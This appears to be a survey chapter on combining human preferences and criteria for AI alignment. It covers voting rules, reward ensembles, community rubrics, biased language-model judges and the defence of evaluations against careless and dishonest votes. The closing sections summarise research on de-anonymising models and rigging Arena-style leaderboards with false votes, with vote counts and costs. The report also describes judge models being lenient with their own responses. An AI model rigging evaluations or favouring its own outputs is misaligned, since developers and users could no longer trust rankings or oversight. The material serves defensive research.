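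A more serious problem is that bridging can hide a minority's correct judgment. Suppose ten pharmacists among the 100 users notice that a response gives a dangerous dose, while the other 90 approve of it. If the pharmacists form their own group, the response scores 0.08. If they are spread evenly over two groups of 50, it scores 0.78. Grouping users by voting patterns is unlikely to separate the pharmacists if they vote like everyone else on other questions. A group whose members all make the same mistake can also block a true statement. Developers should check the dose against a medical source instead of asking any group to vote on it.

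### Different results for different people

These rules matter less if users can get different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone faces the same lottery between the responses, the average benefit is ½, whatever the odds. Giving each type the response it values raises the average to 1.

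The usual approach is to sort raters into groups and train a separate reward model on each group's judgements. Demographic groups are a poor basis for this. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred people's values from their past judgements and clustered people by those values. The clusters predicted ratings far better than demographic groups of the same size did.

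Groups can also overlap. A user might be a nurse, a beginner and a French speaker, and with ten such groups there are up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues avoid splitting the data this way with an algorithm that keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. They prove that with enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that maximal lotteries give the whole population. The number of comparisons needed rises only slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need many more users.

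In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery. The gain depends on whether the groups predict preferences. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, its distortion can approach 1, while groups unrelated to preferences do not improve the guarantee. The developer must also know each user's groups when the model responds, which may mean storing information that users would rather keep private.

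### Reward models that split like the population

Developers can also represent disagreement without knowing who belongs to which group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble, a small set of reward models, and give each model a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. On the meat question, a model with a weight of 0.6 could score D higher, and another with a weight of 0.4 could score N higher.

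They measure the error for each pair as the squared difference between the two shares. A single reward model has to treat D as the choice of either everyone or nobody, so its error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. To build an ensemble, they train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, and then adjust all the weights. They repeat this until extra models stop helping.

The method was tested on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human votes. Ensembles of two to four reward models had lower errors than the best possible single reward model, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked new responses differently, so they weren't copies of one another. To use the method, a developer needs several judgements of each pair.

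A calibrated ensemble reproduces how many people hold each view, but it can't identify those people. Many different ensembles fit the same votes, and a model in the ensemble might combine opinions that no real person holds together. Some models could also be extreme, but Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the worst outliers without losing much calibration.

The developer then trains one language model on each reward model and has three ways to use them:

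- Show users several responses, or combine them into one. For the meat question, this might mean a survey of views followed by a direct answer.
- Let users pick the model that suits them. All 100 users could then get the response they prefer, if they find the setting.
- Choose a model at random according to the weights. This keeps responses varied, which is useful for stories or images, but on the meat question it has the same drawback as random dictatorship and satisfies only 52 users on average.

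A full ensemble is often unnecessary. If most complaints come from one disagreement, the developer can write two defaults and ask users to choose between them. Halpern and colleagues keep the ensemble small partly because fitting a model closely to each person could reinforce that person's biases and create echo chambers. They also say a neutral answer may be safer than a calibrated one on highly contested questions. On the meat question, that would mean giving everyone N, which 60 of the 100 users don't want.

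### Does keeping disagreement improve training?

An experiment presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 tested this directly. Ali and colleagues had about three people rate each response for toxicity on a five-point scale. The raters gave different marks to roughly 85% of the responses. The researchers then prepared the ratings for training in five ways and measured how much each reduced the toxicity of the trained model's responses:

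| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The results are averages over seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, so they don't depend on a quirk of one small model.

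Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects how strongly the outvoted raters felt. When the researchers kept every rating but reduced the scale to agree or disagree, the change in toxicity shrank to −0.198, which also suggests that the strength of agreement or disagreement matters. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly partly because that method discarded most of the responses and left too little data.

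GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the models' responses to prompts about gender as less toxic. Those scores don't measure whether raters in the minority were happier with the result. To find out, someone would have to ask those raters to compare the model trained on every rating with the model trained on majority votes. The experiment also had a goal that most people share, which was to make responses less toxic. The meat question has no such shared goal, so no similar score could show which way of training was better.

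### Which rule for which decision

When a choice affects everyone but matters little to anyone, such as how many headings to use, the developer can give everyone the majority winner. Maximal lotteries are a good way to find it because they are less affected by duplicates than Bradley-Terry scores are, and they need no extra data.

If a change could seriously hurt a few people, votes aren't enough. The developer should ask how strongly people feel and set a limit on the harm to any group before looking at the results. For example, a change that makes medical answers shorter might please most users but leave some patients without a warning they need. A limit would stop the change even if a large majority favored it.

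Bridging is most useful for written principles that people on different sides will have to live with. The developer could adopt the statements that score well and publish the most divisive ones next to them with each group's votes, so that nobody assumes people agree on an issue the principles leave out.

When each person can get what they want without affecting anyone else, as with tone or length, a user setting is better than any of these rules. If few users would find the setting, the developer can use groups to choose a default and let people change it.

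Running several rules on the same judgements takes little effort. If they all pick the same response, the developer doesn't need to settle which rule is fairest. On the meat question they disagree. Majority margins favour D, while Polis's formula, applied to the thumbs ratings, favours N. Total benefit also favours N if the 40 care three times as much as the 60. D has more supporters, but more D supporters can accept N than N supporters can accept D. If the developer must choose one default, N is therefore easier to defend, and a setting would give the 60 their direct answer.

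## Merging user-written criteria and tests into shared rubrics

When a user votes for the neutral survey (N) over the direct view (D), the developer still doesn't know what the survey should contain. Suppose the developer asks the 100 users to write what a good response to the meat question should do. One user writes "give both sides", another "present the arguments for and against", and a third "tell me what you think". Others want figures on emissions, no lecturing, or simply honesty. The developer can act on some of these criteria immediately, for example by adding the figures and checking that new responses include them.

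Criteria are harder to combine than votes because people write them in their own words. Two criteria may mean nearly the same thing, so counting both would give that idea double weight, and a third may conflict with them. A criterion like "be honest" may matter most to the person who wrote it, but developers can't tell from it what to change, and two people could disagree about whether a response passes. To turn such a list into a shared rubric (a set of criteria for scoring responses), someone has to discard unusable items, merge duplicates and settle conflicts, and each step can change which response scores highest.

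### How CoVal shortened 15,000 criteria

OpenAI published both the criteria from its CoVal project and the short rubrics made from them. About 1,000 participants each saw up to 20 prompts on parts of OpenAI's model specification where people could reasonably differ, such as when a model should stay objective. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria and any they added on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers also led OpenAI to change the specification in August 2025.

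Hitzig and colleagues first used language models to remove unusable criteria. Some were only comments, such as "+1" and "I like this". One criterion told the model both to be neutral and to take a side, and others were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to check. That left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt. The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria as participants wrote them, including typos and contradictions.

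For the reduced version, a process combining language models and human review rewrote every criterion as something a response should do. For example, participants gave a negative rating to hinting that poorer people are lazy, so the criterion became an instruction not to imply this. The process then merged criteria with the same meaning and selected up to four compatible criteria per prompt, favoring those with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts had four, and the rest had two or three.

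The prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy went from 13 criteria to four. Four of the original 13 were differently worded requests for data, trials or past examples, and the reduced rubric merges them into one criterion about evidence. Two others require the pros and cons and a discussion of how a basic income would affect people's incentive to work, and the fourth is the one about laziness. Merging the requests for evidence loses little, and a response that tried to meet all 13 criteria would be far too long.

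Other changes matter more. One participant wanted the model to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. Another wanted the pros and cons "in order to come to its conclusion", which suggests the response should reach one. The reduced rubric requires pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion. A response that weighed the evidence and gave a judgement could satisfy both participants but lose points under the reduced rubric. This is the same choice as between D and N, and merging the criteria settled it in favour of N.

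### How much one person's criterion weighs

Hitzig and colleagues score a response with the full version by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest achievable total. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so if the average rating stays the same, it takes 16 times as many raters to double the weight.

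If 16 people rate a criterion at 5 on average, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates 10 has the same weight, 10 × 1 = 10, although no one else saw it.

Criteria that only one person has rated are common. If all six ready-made criteria remained after the cleaning, about nine of the 15 criteria on a typical prompt came from single participants. People also tend to write criteria they care about, so they probably rate their own highly. Suppose the nine have an average rating of 8, while 16 people rate each of the six ready-made ones at 4 on average. The nine then have a total weight of 72 and the six a total of 48, so 60% of the score depends on criteria that only one person has rated.

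On the meat question, suppose all 100 users rate the criterion "takes a clear side". The 60 who prefer D give it 3, and the 40 who prefer N, who care three times as much, give it −9. The average is −1.8 and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2, so the weight is −5.7. One user then adds "includes a vegan recipe" and rates it 10, which gives it a weight of 10. Because that outweighs the criterion all 100 users rated, a response that takes a side and ends with a recipe scores 4.3 before the final division, while a neutral survey without a recipe scores 0.

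Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement. If 50 users rated "takes a clear side" at 10 and 50 rated it at −10, its weight would be zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cared about.

A criterion that only one person wrote arguably deserves some weight, because that person may have noticed a problem that everyone else missed. A mild preference for headings shared by 16 people shouldn't outweigh a pharmacist's criterion "gives the maximum daily dose". But the pharmacist's criterion and the recipe each have a single rating of 10, so any formula based only on ratings will give them the same weight.

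A second round of ratings, like the voting on statements in Polis, would help with the recipe. Having ten other people rate each of the nine participant-written criteria on all 986 prompts would take about 89,000 ratings, or roughly 90 per participant. Participants had already given up to 120 each. The pharmacist's criterion should go to a medical expert instead, since other users may not know why it matters.

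Without a second round, the developer can treat every criterion as if four more people had rated it zero. The average for a criterion that only one person rated then falls from 10 to 2, while the average for the one that 16 people rated falls only from 5 to 4. Using the median instead of the average wouldn't help, because the median of one rating is that rating.

The decision to merge two criteria can matter more than any rating. If three users each write "cites studies" in different words and rate it 10, the three criteria have a total weight of 30. If they are merged into one criterion with three raters, its weight is about 13. Counting them separately lets duplicates distort the score. However, when three people independently think of the same criterion, the developer learns that it matters to more than one person, so it makes sense to merge the wording but record how many people asked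 for the criterion.

### Do the rubrics predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores in a second study with 982 participants and 140 of the prompts. Of the participants, 685 had taken part in the first study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. They ranked three responses to each prompt: the most popular response from the first study, a rewrite of it that incorporated up to three criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

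When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Disagreement among people limits how accurately any single score can predict their preferences. If a pair of responses splits people 60–40, the best possible prediction is right for 60% of them, and two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time. The score's accuracy should therefore be compared with how often two raters choose the same winner, which Hitzig and colleagues chart alongside their results.

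The scores did better at predicting the crowd's overall ranking, which Hitzig and colleagues calculated by averaging each response's position across participants (equivalent to Borda's rule). The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd and the reduced version 76%, or about 2.3 of the three pairs per prompt. On the four responses from the original study, the figures were 61% and 58%. The two sets of responses differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that accuracy depends a good deal on which responses people are ranking.

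One of the three responses in the second study had been rewritten to meet the criteria, so the study partly tested whether giving people what they asked for makes a response more popular. That is useful to a developer who plans to do the same, but less useful for judging how well the scores would rank ordinary responses from different models. Small differences in score also predicted preferences only slightly better than chance, so developers should give them little weight.

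### What the short version does to minorities

The reduced version, with four criteria instead of about 15, predicted the crowd's ranking as well as the full one did. But a rubric can predict the average ranking well without representing anyone outside the majority. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

Averaging can even reverse what some people asked for. On the meat question, "takes a clear side" has a negative average, so rewriting it as a positive criterion would produce "does not take a side". Responses that take a side would then lose points, even though 60 users want a direct view. If everyone cared equally, the average would be positive, and the 40 users who prefer N would see the responses they like lose points instead.

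The rubric for the parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay has a related problem. One of its four criteria requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Meeting both is hard, although the process was supposed to keep only compatible criteria. Many religious parents would also reject the second criterion.

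Hitzig and colleagues suggest either removing a disputed criterion to check whether the models still rank in the same order, or reporting results separately for subgroups. The full version allows either approach because it keeps the conflicting criteria. For the meat question, the developer could write one rubric for people who want a direct view and another for people who want a survey. Both rubrics would include criteria that both groups support, such as accurate figures on emissions.

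### How Weval runs tests that users write

Users can also write whole tests, which Weval calls blueprints. A blueprint is a text file with one or more prompts, a list of criteria for each and, optionally, the models to test. Language-model judges score the plain-language criteria, usually on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and software checks the rest. Authors can also test longer conversations in which the model writes some of the turns.

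Authors can give a criterion extra weight. In an example from Weval's guide, a critical criterion counts three times as much as a standard one. A response that fully meets the critical criterion and half meets the standard one scores (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4, or 87.5%.

They can also list alternative sets of criteria, and the response gets the score of whichever set it meets best. This handles some conflicts well. A blueprint for the meat question could accept either a clear view with reasons or a fair survey that takes no side, so both D and N could get full marks. However, the test would then show only that a response suits somebody, who may not be the user who asked.

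Alternatives can have a large effect on the score. In another example from the guide, a response averages 75% on three required criteria and 10% on the better of two alternatives. According to one passage, the alternatives count as a single criterion among the others, which would give 59%. The formula that follows gives them half the total weight, however many required criteria there are, so the score is 42.5%. An author who adds one optional way to pass may therefore change the test much more than intended.

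Anyone can write a blueprint in Weval's online editor, try it on current models for free and propose it for the public library. Weval's software regularly checks the library for new or outdated blueprints and runs them, so authors can see whether an update has made a model worse on their test.

Some of the criteria come from language models. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* explains that the prompts for a test on Sri Lanka came from Factum, a Sri Lankan think tank, but Google's Gemini Deep Research assembled the rubrics from a collection of research. This saves experts time, but someone who knows the subject should check whether the criteria reflect what the experts care about.

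The Collective Intelligence Project has also tried to get agreement on criteria before using them. It brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the US to discuss what counts as political bias in an AI model. Their discussions produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and the project reports a consensus of more than 70% across the political groups. That is a better basis for a shared rubric than criteria each rated by one person, though up to 30% may still disagree, and on this topic they may be the most likely to complain.

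### Combining tests from different people

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that communities should write their own tests because a few experts can't cover every use, and that combining these tests turns narrow insights into broad understanding. Weval's leaderboards combine tests by averaging their scores. The safety and integrity score, for example, covers hallucination, flattery, bias and responses to mental health crises. A model that scores 80% could be fairly good at all four or terrible at one, so developers can't tell from the average what to fix.

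Other parts of Weval are more useful to a developer. One tool compares a model's score on each prompt with the average of other models and lists the prompts where the model is furthest behind. Another collects the worst responses, and a third marks the passages that broke a criterion.

Averaging also lets duplicate tests change the result. Suppose model A scores 80% on a haiku test and 60% on a test of drug doses, while model B scores 64% and 78%. B leads by 71% to 70%. If someone submits a second copy of the haiku test, A leads by about 73% to 69%. To prevent this, the developer can first average similar tests and then average across the groups, which restores B's lead. But someone has to decide which tests are similar. Two tests with different prompts may still measure the same thing if the same models do well on both.

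Three other projects collect tests or results from many people. In January 2026, Google's data science platform Kaggle launched Community Benchmarks, which lets users write tasks, group them into benchmarks and run them on leading models (Aaron and Risdal, *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, 2026). *Community Evals* (Hugging Face, 2026) announced a system that lets any user of the model-sharing site submit a model's score on an established benchmark. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and database for results. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

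| | Who may contribute | How tests are weighted | What happens to duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weval | Anyone can propose a test | Authors weight criteria and prompts; leaderboards average across tests | An average counts both copies |
| Kaggle | Kaggle users | Authors choose which tasks to include | Each benchmark has its own leaderboard, so a copy doesn't affect the original |
| Hugging Face | Anyone can submit scores, but only for shortlisted benchmarks | Each benchmark has its own leaderboard | Scores from the model's author and from other users can both appear |
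| Every Eval Ever | Anyone, subject to automatic checks and a maintainer's approval | No overall score | Software flags likely duplicates but keeps them |

Kaggle's approach is best for someone choosing a model for their own work, because nobody else's tests affect the ranking. A developer who wants to learn from all the benchmarks together still has to combine them. Hugging Face gives users less influence over what to measure, since its first shortlist had only four benchmarks. It also lets model authors hide scores that other users submit, so companies can easily hide bad results.

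Every Eval Ever keeps likely duplicates because results that look the same may have been obtained differently. One version of Meta's LLaMA model scored 63.7 on a well-known benchmark in one report and 48.8 in another because the two reports used different software to run the test. Every Eval Ever stores both results with whatever is known about how they were obtained, and lets analysts decide which ones to count. Much of that information is missing, including the service or platform that ran the model for 98% of the results.

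A shared format also saves money. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports an estimate that reproducing the results in the database could cost up to $370,000. But Every Eval Ever only partly supports human preference judgements, and it was designed mainly to record how someone ran a test. For personal evaluations, a developer would also need to know whose standards a test reflects. Contributors could add this information in the format's field for additional details.

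### Where language-model judges go wrong

A language-model judge scores most plain-language criteria, so its mistakes affect the results. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as often as people agree with one another, even on subjective questions.

That is a reasonable standard for predicting what people in general prefer, but personal criteria require a higher one. If a user writes "don't lecture me", that user decides what counts as a lecture, so a judge that agrees with ten other people about it can still be wrong.

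*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to choose one interpretation of a criterion to apply it. In its example, an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias tells the judge to flag responses that invalidate the user's viewpoint. People with different political views may disagree about when a correction invalidates a viewpoint, but the score reflects only the judge's interpretation.

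One verdict in CoVal's published scores appears to be wrong. On the prompt about the family's beliefs, GPT-5-Chat gets credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Its response advises kindness and respect, but it leaves a blank for the family's own belief and never affirms that the two are equally legitimate.

Judges also tend to be lenient with their own responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another. They began with criteria that software can check, such as a ban on commas, so they knew the right answers. Even then, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed response if they had written it themselves.

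On HealthBench, a medical test with 48,562 criteria, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria that describe something to avoid and for subjective topics such as communication, and "Don't lecture me" fits both descriptions. Pombal and colleagues had no definitive answers for these criteria, so they compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models.

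Two of the tested models, Qwen 3 30B and gpt-oss-120B, are the same or nearly the same as Weval's default judges. On HealthBench, neither favoured its own responses by much, but Qwen's verdicts differed from the majority's on 19% of criteria and gpt-oss's on 13%. The 13% may be too low because gpt-oss was one of the five models in the majority vote. For Weval, ordinary mistakes may therefore be a bigger problem than self-preference.

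Judges can be consistently too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with human experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with 89–98% of the criterion violations that the experts found, but they also failed responses that the experts had passed. Agreement was 78–84% on whether a response addressed the requirements and only 50–66% on the more subjective question of whether it was clear how to carry out the plan.

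More detailed instructions can replace one error with another. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), judges that had only a definition of inappropriate values missed many violations. With a rubric that required them to fail a text for a single violation, they caught more violations but rejected much more acceptable content. Accuracy also varied by language. With the definition alone, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 83% of French texts and 66% of Chinese ones. A developer who used such a judge to compare users' satisfaction across countries could mistake its errors for cultural differences.

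Small changes in the wording or order of criteria can also affect the verdict, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics. Merging rewrites what people wrote, so the merged criteria may produce different scores from the originals even when the two look equivalent to a person.

Several judges are usually better than one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as its members, though some bias remained. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. Agreement between two strong judges is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

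### Checking a judge against the people who wrote the criteria

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat different countries in political conflicts, checked its judge in three ways. It repeated the scoring with a judge from another company, hid the countries' names in some responses, and had two people rate 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judge's scores. The main conclusions held up. Developers can use the same checks for personal criteria, but the human ratings should come from the people who wrote the criteria.

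For each important criterion, the author could mark 50 responses as passing or failing without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge graded them. About half should be responses the judge passed, and the rest ones it failed. If nearly all the responses were good, a judge that passed everything would agree with the author almost every time without catching any failures. The author should also mark ten of the responses again a week later, because a judge can't be expected to match an author whose own marks change.

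The developer should then compare the judge's results with people's results separately for each model. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with criteria written by experts, subtracts the share of criteria that people passed from the share that the judge passed. It then takes the gap between the most favoured and least favoured model. For example, if a judge is 5 points too generous to one model and 8 points too harsh on another, the gap is 13 points, so the judge's bias alone could explain a 10-point lead for the first model.

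If the judge's errors are similar for all models, the developer can correct for them. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the responses that the author would pass and 10% of those the author would fail. If it passes 60% of a new model's responses, the share the author would pass is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 71%. These error rates have to come from a representative mix of responses, or from a sample reweighted to match one. With only 50 marked responses, the corrected figure is quite uncertain.

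This is too much work for all 15,000 of CoVal's criteria, but it is feasible for the few that decide a result. Many authors would probably take part, since 685 of CoVal's roughly 1,000 participants came back for the second study. When the author and the judge disagree, the developer can ask the author why, reword the criterion with them, and test the new wording on fresh responses. If the author and the judge still disagree, people rather than a model should check responses against that criterion.

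## Guarding against false, careless and coordinated votes

When a criterion's author marks 50 responses to check a judge, the developer relies on that person to read them and answer honestly. The developer relies on voters and raters in the same way. On the meat question, 60 of the 100 users prefer the direct view (D) and 40 prefer the neutral survey (N). Four things could spoil this count. Some users may click without reading, and others may read carefully but exaggerate how much they care. An online forum may send 50 more people who really do prefer N, or one person may register 50 accounts and vote for N with all of them.

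The forum and the fake accounts both turn a 60–40 win for D into a 90–60 win for N. But the 150 votes come from 150 people in the forum case and from about 100 in the fake-account case.

### Careless votes

Users who click at random pull every result towards a tie. If 20 of the 100 users do this and the other 80 split 60–40 in favour of D, D gets 48 + 10 = 58 votes instead of 60. D still leads, and collecting more votes makes its lead clearer. A user who always clicks on the left does more damage, unless the developer shows each model's response on the left in half of the comparisons.

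Small shifts matter more on a leaderboard, where many models have similar scores. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and replaced some of them with random ones. Replacing 10% moved one of their three test models up five places and another down five, while the third did not move. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their ranks depended on relatively few votes. The share of real votes that are careless is unknown.

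Control questions that any attentive person can answer correctly, such as a choice between a relevant response and an irrelevant one, can identify careless users. With five such questions, someone who clicks at random gets at least four right 19% of the time, compared with 98% for someone who has a 95% chance of answering each correctly. The questions add five comparisons per person, which some honest users will find annoying. The correct answers have to be beyond dispute. If the developer used the meat question as a control and counted D as correct, it would exclude all 40 users who prefer N.

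Developers can make the same mistake less visibly by excluding people who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students judge responses to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Even with clear guidelines and unlimited time, the students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A filter based on agreement would have classed them as careless.

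Zhao and colleagues think comparing users' overall rankings of models may work better, because people who disagree about single responses tend to agree more about which models are good. They also suggest asking for written reasons, which takes honest users longer but makes random clicking less attractive.

### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard.

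| Votes from | Removals that change the top model | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked higher. In each vote, a user preferred a response from a model ranked below 40th to one from the version that came second. The users may have been careless, or the weaker model may have given the better response.

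These figures describe the worst case, because the method searches for the most influential votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes in the same data could change the leader, because the top two models were very close, but that changing 30 random votes barely affected the ranking. Making a model overtake its rival by more than the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. Treating close scores as a tie therefore gives developers some protection, but they will be able to name a winner less often.

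MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust than the open leaderboards. But it also compared only six models, and wide gaps between models are harder to reverse, so the expert raters may explain only part of the difference.

Any developer can do a simple version of this check by counting how many people would have to change their vote to reverse a result. For the meat question, that number is 11. If D led by 51 to 49, it would be two.

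### Exaggeration and the median

People who vote carefully, and only once, can still distort a result by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Suppose ten people rate a criterion on the −10 to 10 scale used in OpenAI's CoVal project. Seven rate it +3 and three rate it −3, so the mean is (21 − 9) / 10 = +1.2 and the developer adopts the criterion. If the three report −10 instead, the mean falls to (21 − 30) / 10 = −0.9 and the developer drops it. The median, or middle value when the ratings are in order, is +3 in both cases.

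The median is stable because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer ratings are, which is also its main weakness. If the three people really do feel −10, perhaps because the criterion would make the model useless to them, the median is still +3. When there are two camps, it reflects only the larger one. The developer could compromise by using the mean on a scale from −5 to 5. The three could then lower the mean only to +0.6, but people with very strong feelings couldn't fully express them.

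People who only rank the options can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In an earlier example, the developer added N2, a slightly worse wording of N, and N won under Borda's rule with an average win share of 70% against D's 60%. If 21 of D's 60 supporters pretend to prefer N2 to N, N's share falls to 59.5% and D wins.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule fully solves this problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from three or more options, accept any set of rankings, and allow any option to win. Under any such rule, either the same person's favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

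The median avoids this result when the options lie on a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose five users want responses of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words. If the developer uses the mean, which is 200, the user who wants 300 can get exactly that by asking for 800. The median is 150, and it stays there if this user asks for 800. Asking for less than 150 would move it further from 300, so this user gains nothing by lying.

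This protection works for one scale at a time. If the developer keeps only the four criteria with the highest medians, a user might give a criterion they like a low rating to make room for one they like more.

### What strategyproof training gives up

Training a model on human feedback involves many features of a response at once, which makes it harder to guarantee that raters are honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

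However, fully guaranteeing honest votes can make the result much worse for the raters as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With 100 raters, that is 1%. The method must either let one fixed person decide everything or choose between only two fixed options. In the worst case, that person's choice is bad for everyone else, or both options are bad for everybody.

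They also propose a compromise that uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much that person cares about each feature, then takes the median for each feature. It requires that the developer can change each feature independently, which is often unrealistic because, for example, a response with more evidence is usually longer. If the condition holds, people gain less from lying as they make more comparisons. But part of the method's possible error grows with the number of people. To keep that part constant with ten times as many people, each person would have to make 100 times as many comparisons.

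Wojtowicz and colleagues instead give up information about how strongly people feel. They prove that nobody gains by lying if people vote separately on each pair of responses and the rule counts only which response they prefer. Their model assumes that the benefits from separate decisions add up. A minority that cares much more can lose, as with any head count.

Another option is to pay people in a way that rewards honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites several such proposals and notes that existing ways of combining feedback over time mostly assume that workers are truthful. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Payments seem more suitable for hired raters than for millions of users.

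Developers could also have a computer search for a rule that leaves people little to gain by lying. An and Du warn that such rules can look safe during training and then fail when someone searches harder for a way to gain by lying.

Most raters of everyday responses probably have little reason to exaggerate, so averages are usually fine there. Medians and simple majority votes make more sense for contested topics, where people care about the outcome and may know how the developer calculates it.

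### What it takes to rig a leaderboard

Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change Arena's ranking. Arena hides the models' names during blind votes, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they could recognise a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy.

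The researchers then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard that had no defences. About 700 false votes moved the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 did the same for the fifth-placed model. The main expense was a one-off $440 or so for software to recognise the target model. But the attacker had to keep submitting prompts until that model appeared, so the 3,100 votes required about 206,000 prompts, and sites can detect or limit that much activity.

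*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated new votes on top of about 1.7 million historical ones. About 27,000 rigged votes raised one model 15 places, while the same number of normal votes raised it one place. The method needed fewer prompts because a vote on any two models slightly changes the scores of all the others. *InterPol* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from 45,800 to 22,200 simulated interactions to move a model from fifth place to first.

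Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added as many as 10,000 false votes to a set of about 100,000 and raised some models by 15 to 20 places. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes. They found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard, so the same small rise might take around 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

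All these results come from simulations, and Arena's operators told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. A developer's own survey is much easier to manipulate, since 21 fake accounts could decide the meat question.

### Making fake accounts expensive

A limit on prompts per account forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of 100, the 206,000 prompts in the simulation would require 2,060 accounts. If each account needs an email address or phone number, honest users can use one they already have, while the attacker has to obtain thousands. The per-person caps that keep heavy contributors from dominating a vote also help.

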